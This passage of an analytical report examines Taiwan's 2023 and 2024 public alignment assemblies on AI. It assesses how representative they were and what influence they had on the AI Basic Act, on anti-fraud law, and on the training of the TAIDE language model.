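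Owen Lu and Tiffany Hsu of National Chengchi University concluded from their AI-generated summaries of the discussions that participants in Taipei talked mostly about ethical issues, while those in Tainan concentrated more on practical uses of AI and on whether the law could keep up. Their conclusion fits the two lists reasonably well, especially the Tainan participants' interest in industry and regulation.

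But the published recommendations are instructions for ministries, companies and competition organisers, not constitutions for a language model, which cannot hold a public hearing or set up a review committee. Only a few could become principles for a model, such as leaving part of a decision to humans, respecting human values, giving sources and disclosing that AI made something. The two cities were close on most of these. They differed most on how much the state should compel, which a model does not decide when it answers a question.

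Separate principles may have come from the full discussions. In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Turan and Tang discuss video recordings of both workshops. The ministry was using the transcripts to adjust TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. But one workshop per city cannot show that people in Taipei and Tainan hold different values. Each workshop had only about 50 participants, and the ministry did not publish where they lived. A different mix of experts or a few persuasive speakers could have produced the same contrast between two workshops in Taipei.

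### The authority of the results

moda made a large claim for the workshops. It wrote that the participants represented the people, and that their opinions were "sufficient to serve as the legitimate foundation" for national governance. Its argument was that individuals and groups close to the issues had taken part and had given professional opinions from all parts of society.

Much of this conflicts with the limits the organisers described. They acknowledged that design was heavily overrepresented and that not all participants were front-line users of AI. Participants named law and education among the fields that AI might affect most, yet people from those two fields, business, medicine and the social sciences together made up less than 40 per cent of the participants. The workshops could still give the ministry informed advice, especially from designers.

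For future events, the organisers suggested separate sessions for different groups, some by invitation and some open to volunteers. They recommended systematic or purposive sampling for events that need to represent society. Systematic sampling takes, say, every tenth name from a list, so a sample from a list of Ideathon entrants could represent only those entrants. Purposive sampling chooses people for particular characteristics, which can bring in missing groups but doesn't show how common their opinions are.

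The workshops also covered six themes, which was too many for what participants knew. Some contributions came from research or practical experience and others from imagination, and participants did not always fully understand the theme they had been given. The organisers concluded that citizens' agreement alone cannot solve the problems of applying AI, and that deeper analysis needs people with real contact, training or experience. They proposed that future workshops take a single theme or focus on one occupation or industry.

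This is in tension with the ministry's stated aim that everyone should be able to decide the direction of AI. However, the experience need not be technical. Teachers at a workshop could say a lot about AI in homework without knowing how to build a model. Narrower subjects would also leave more time to find out why people disagree. Tang told the AI Objectives Institute that discussion software that cannot find the "crux" of a disagreement is "just a glorified focus group". The Taipei list records that a few tables saw no need for tracing but does not give their reasons, so an official who reads it cannot tell whether a better design would have satisfied them.

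The organisers warned that the workshops might not affect policy, because only agencies with the relevant powers could carry out the recommendations and participants rarely have time to follow what happens afterwards. They added that a lively discussion can raise expectations that the civil service does not meet. They advised the ministry to stay in touch with the more experienced participants, interview them regularly and hold further meetings for particular occupations. They also wanted future events on imminent policy questions to be directly connected to the people making the policy. None of these measures would oblige an agency to reply to a recommendation or explain why it had rejected one.

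## What became of the results in policy and in AI models

CIP had promised that the results would shape the Ideathon and enter government policy within a year. Wendy Hsueh, who worked at the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda), said in the ministry's *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui* that a public discussion becomes "invalid" if its results do not lead back to government policy. Tang broadly agreed, but thought that a discussion with no effect on policy could still help the groups involved trust each other.

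At the same meeting, Turan asked how a government could give clearer credit to the ideas behind its decisions. US agencies can receive millions of comments on a proposed rule and promise to take them into account, but it is unclear what that means in practice. The influence of the 2023 assembly is also hard to trace. Many people were asking for labels, training and human oversight, so a later policy that resembles one of the assembly's recommendations may have come from elsewhere.

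### The Ideathon and the rules for officials

The assembly could most easily influence the Ideathon, because the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) ran it. The ministry planned to revise one of the workshop topics and use it as "the submission method for the next Ideathon". But the survey voters and the two workshops had each favoured a different method, so the ministry would have had to choose between them.

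The plan shows only what moda intended. A later rule on disclosure, which the groups at most tables in Taipei had wanted, would be weak evidence of influence, since the organisers of any competition that receives AI-made pictures have reason to ask how entrants made them. It would be better evidence if moda explained which recommendation it had followed and why.

The cabinet's guidelines on officials' use of generative AI came too early to draw on the workshop recommendations. The ministry described the guidelines as "recently published" when it announced that the workshops had taken place, months before the university team finished writing up the results. At the ministry's October 2023 *Meeting with OpenAI*, Tang said the guidelines banned officials from using generative AI on personal or confidential data unless the model ran offline on local machines and passed security checks. Survey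 voters had also worried about leaks, but the cabinet did not necessarily get the idea from them.

moda did promise something further at the workshops. It would work with a think tank of the National Science and Technology Council on rules and training for the use of AI in government. This is close to the training for officials that survey voters had wanted. However, moda set no date and did not commit itself to any particular recommendation.

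### The evaluation centre and the AI Basic Act

moda opened its AI Product and System Evaluation Center on 6 December 2023 to test whether AI systems are trustworthy. Tang had told OpenAI that the ministry would use alignment assemblies to crowdsource the tests. As Tang described the plan elsewhere, society would help to set the criteria and the centre would apply them.

Tang described the progress of this work in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, in April 2024. The ministry had combined criteria from American, European and international standards. Software could test some of them, while others needed experts or the public, and the assemblies were meant to help with those. Only the accuracy criterion was partly Taiwan's own. In Tang's example, a model asked to translate "potato" into Taiwanese Mandarin should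 answer 馬鈴薯 and not 土豆, the usual word in mainland China. This test served the ministry's aim of making AI fit Taiwan, but it was based on Taiwan's official vocabulary rather than a citizens' recommendation.

The AI Basic Act was the most important law that the assembly might have affected. On its web page about the partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project, moda wrote that it hoped to inform policymakers while the cabinet was drafting the Act. The legislature passed it at the end of 2025, according to *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. It took effect on 14 January 2026, according to *Day 15：台灣 AI 治理制度地圖* (2026), a set of study notes by 熊熊工程師. The Act sets out principles and divides responsibilities, and leaves much of the practical work to other rules and bodies.

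That work was under way by the second half of 2026:

- **23 June:** Premier Cho Jung-tai chaired the first meeting of a national AI strategy committee. It adopted a vision of "sovereign AI" based on local data and on free and democratic values, as reported in CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026).
- **7 July:** moda issued a framework with 3 classes and 20 subclasses of AI risk, which ministries are to use in reviewing their own applications and laws. The details are in CNA's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026).
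- **July:** moda published assessments of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender. Experts put deepfakes among the top three risks in all of them.

Tseng (2026), in *From principles to practice*, still treated the whole framework as emerging that month.

People at the assembly also worried about false content and wanted AI to fit local values, but those shared concerns don't show that the assembly influenced a law passed more than two years later. Other groups were also trying to influence it. Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan told Tang in 2023 that vTaiwan intended to hold its own consultation on the draft as soon as the government released it. Even a mention of "public consultation on AI" in a drafting paper could therefore refer to a different process. Evidence of the assembly's influence would have to connect a clause of the Act to a particular recommendation.

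### A constitution for TAIDE

The plan for AI models was more unusual. Before the workshops, Tang wanted to turn the results into a low-rank adapter and see whether it could make an existing model follow the participants' norms. A low-rank adapter is a small add-on to a language model. The model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers that training adjusts. Developers can leave a matrix W unchanged and add the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

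W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Developers then train only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W contains. This takes little compute, and they can replace the adapter later if the community changes its views.

An adapter stores a change in behaviour, but developers still have to decide what the change should be. Tang looked to Anthropic's constitutional training method for this. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle from its constitution and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the improved answers. The model can also compare pairs of answers and pick the one that fits the principles better, which provides more training data.

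Tang said that workshop organisers would make a long transcript of the norms that people had agreed on, and developers would use it to train a model that behaved "exactly" as the participants wanted. That is too optimistic, because people disagree, change their minds and make jokes in a full day of discussion, so someone has to decide what they agreed on. Turan and Tang discussed part of this problem, and Tang said that staff still had to read and summarise the recordings carefully, and that a transcript loses non-verbal signals such as sarcasm. A constitution is also at least one level away from the deliberation it is based on, and Tang told OpenAI that the nuance of a deliberation is "completely destroyed" when a summary moves even one level away from it.

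Statements by moda and Tang about using the results in a language model became more definite over time. moda said at the workshops that it would use the discussions to adjust a language model. Tang then told Turan that "we're now using the transcript" to align TAIDE, the National Science and Technology Council's language model. By April 2024, Tang was telling AI companies that the survey and workshops had "co-created" constitutional documents for TAIDE's training and that a pilot model was already on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Tang later said that "we actually tuned" TAIDE with the hopes and fears of people in Taipei and Tainan.

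TAIDE was not moda's own model. Tang called it "the science minister's language model" and said the conversations had given it "some constitutional guidelines". In another talk, Tang said the science ministry was doing the training. The team that trained TAIDE is therefore better placed than Tang to confirm what went into it.

The part about Hugging Face is right. NCHC, Taiwan's national supercomputing centre, says the TAIDE team released TAIDE-LX-7B on 15 April 2024, two days before Tang spoke to the companies. Tang did not name the version but probably meant this one. People downloaded it more than 6,000 times in under two weeks.

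The connection to the assembly is much harder to confirm. National Taiwan University's *TAIDE* lists five features of the model: extra Chinese characters and common words, licensed training data, better performance at tasks such as translation and letter writing, knowledge of Taiwanese culture, and the ability to hold longer conversations. The list does not include a set of principles from the public. A slide deck by TAIDE has the heading "Taiwan values alignment" but does not explain whose values the team used or how it chose them.

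The same question applies to later versions. According to the *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, the team released a new model in February 2026 after further training on Taiwanese data. The training was meant to improve the model's grasp of local culture, geography, history and social nuance, and to make its wording sound less like a translation. These aims concern the model's language and knowledge, whereas a constitution covers how it should behave, such as whether it gives sources for what it says.

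The usual tests would not show what effect a constitution had on a model either. Featherless' *Llama3 TAIDE LX 8B Chat Alpha1* describes an evaluation on tasks like translation between Chinese and English, which a model could do well on with or without a constitution. A proper test would need the list of principles, the recommendations behind them, and two versions of the same model, one trained with the list and one without. Researchers could then check whether the version trained with the list was better at, say, citing sources or leaving decisions to people.

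Anthropic made a similar comparison for its American pilot. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang said the model trained on the public's constitution was as capable as Anthropic's standard version and did better on fairness. Tang's remarks about TAIDE are good evidence that the ministry prepared workshop material for training, and some evidence that the TAIDE team used it. In them, Tang does not identify the principles or show that the model behaved differently as a result.

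### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with the results

Tang said that moda shared its results with OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories so that they could align their models to communal norms. At a meeting with OpenAI in October 2023, Tang told James Hairston, who led the company's international policy work, that all the assembly data would be open and that OpenAI should "feel free to use it". Hairston was interested and wanted to keep talking, but did not commit the company to training or testing a model on the data.

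They were also still discussing much more basic problems. Tang complained that when people asked OpenAI's models to speak Taiwanese, the models produced Cantonese and presented it as Taiwanese. Hairston replied that OpenAI did not yet know the most efficient way to use outside help with languages.

vTaiwan's separate project for OpenAI did not carry the Taiwanese results to the company either. Cui explained that the data for its report came from an international track, in English, and not from the Taiwanese one. Anthropic, for its part, used a similar method to moda's but asked Americans. Both companies were clearly interested in public input, but none of this shows that either of them used what people in Taiwan had said in 2023.

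### The 2024 assembly on information integrity

Tang's strongest claims about results concern the second assembly, which moda held online on 23 March 2024, so they do not show that the 2023 workshops worked.

The design was very different. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the government sent 200,000 random text messages from its official number, 111, and received 1,760 valid replies. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University then selected a sample that matched the population by gender, age and region. In total, 447 people took part in 44 small groups, including 12 groups of digital practitioners, though some of the ministry's tables give the total as 436 people.

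The university used Deliberative Polling, a method from Stanford University. Participants answered a questionnaire, read balanced material, discussed the issues in groups of about ten, put questions to experts and answered the questionnaire again. Stanford's online platform managed the speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk. There were four questions:

- Should large platforms regulate themselves more, or should the government supervise them more?
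- How should platforms use AI to analyse new threats to information integrity?
- How should they use it to help users maintain information integrity?
- How should they use it to raise standards?

This sample was much better than the one in 2023, but it was still not fully representative. Fewer than 1 per cent of the messages produced a valid reply. About 88 per cent of participants had a college degree or higher, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for roughly half. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part.

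Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and moda counted 6 or more as support. These are some of the results:

| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate integrity standards | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 86.2% | −1.0 |
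| The government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Support for disclosing algorithms fell from about 83 to 56 per cent, by far the largest change. Discussion seems to have made people aware of objections to an idea that sounds obviously good at first. The other proposals mostly lost a little support but stayed very popular. At least 71 per cent must have agreed both that platforms should bear the primary responsibility and that the government should bear it, so the poll did not really answer its first question.

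### The meeting with the AI companies

On 17 April 2024, Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and asked them to label AI content and cite sources, suspend users who keep posting deceptive material, and add watermarks or other signs of origin to AI-made media. The companies had to respond within weeks and moda published the transcript, so there was more follow-up than the 2023 organisers could promise.

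Most of the answers described what the companies were already doing or planning. The month before, Google had started requiring labels on realistic AI content on YouTube, but it could not say when penalties would begin. OpenAI was attaching data about their origin to its images and admitted that a screenshot was enough to remove it. Meta was working on labels and detection, but pointed out that AI content is not necessarily harmful. Microsoft replied mainly in writing. The companies had to explain themselves in public at the meeting, but it is hard to find a practice they changed because of the assembly.

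Tang also asked for access to new models so that the evaluation centre could test them before or around their release in Taiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs later reported that all the companies were positive and that Meta and OpenAI had given preliminary agreement. The companies' answers in the transcript are less encouraging. OpenAI thought it could offer something like its existing access for researchers. Meta noted that anyone could test its open models, and promised only to pass the centre's standards on to its product teams. Google preferred to supply documentation and raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets. Its representative agreed to ask colleagues after Tang explained that the centre did not need the model itself. Microsoft said it only licensed its model and could not comment.

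### Fraudulent advertisements

In a later summary of the 2024 assembly, Tang said that 85 per cent of participants agreed with a package of proposals from all 44 groups and that the other 15 per cent "could live with it". Multiparty support in the legislature followed, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

The first part does not match moda's results very well. Several separate proposals had support of around 85 per cent, but the questionnaire had no answer meaning "I could live with it". The remaining respondents were neutral (a score of 5) or opposed (4 or less).

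The assembly's link to the law is plausible but loose. moda wrote that the assembly's findings "correspond to" the cabinet's draft anti-fraud act. The draft banned fraudulent content in online advertisements and required advertisers to disclose deepfakes of people. The disclosure rule overlaps with participants' strong support for labels on AI content. Tang also told the companies that the coming act would include some of the measures they had discussed. But the assembly was about information integrity in general, and the overlap does not show whether its findings or the bill came first.

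Part of the policy certainly predated the 2024 assembly. In late 2023, Tang told the Committee on Generative AI that Taiwan had recently changed the law to make platforms such as Facebook liable for the full amount a user lost to a scam advertisement if someone had reported the ad and the platform left it up.

Judging Tang's figure of 94 per cent also requires a starting point, a definition of an impersonation advertisement and a counting method. Even if the fall was that large, the earlier liability rule, the new act and the platforms' own detection systems could all have contributed. Tang said in 2023 that moda had not fined Facebook under the earlier rule, because the company was actively finding and removing the scams.
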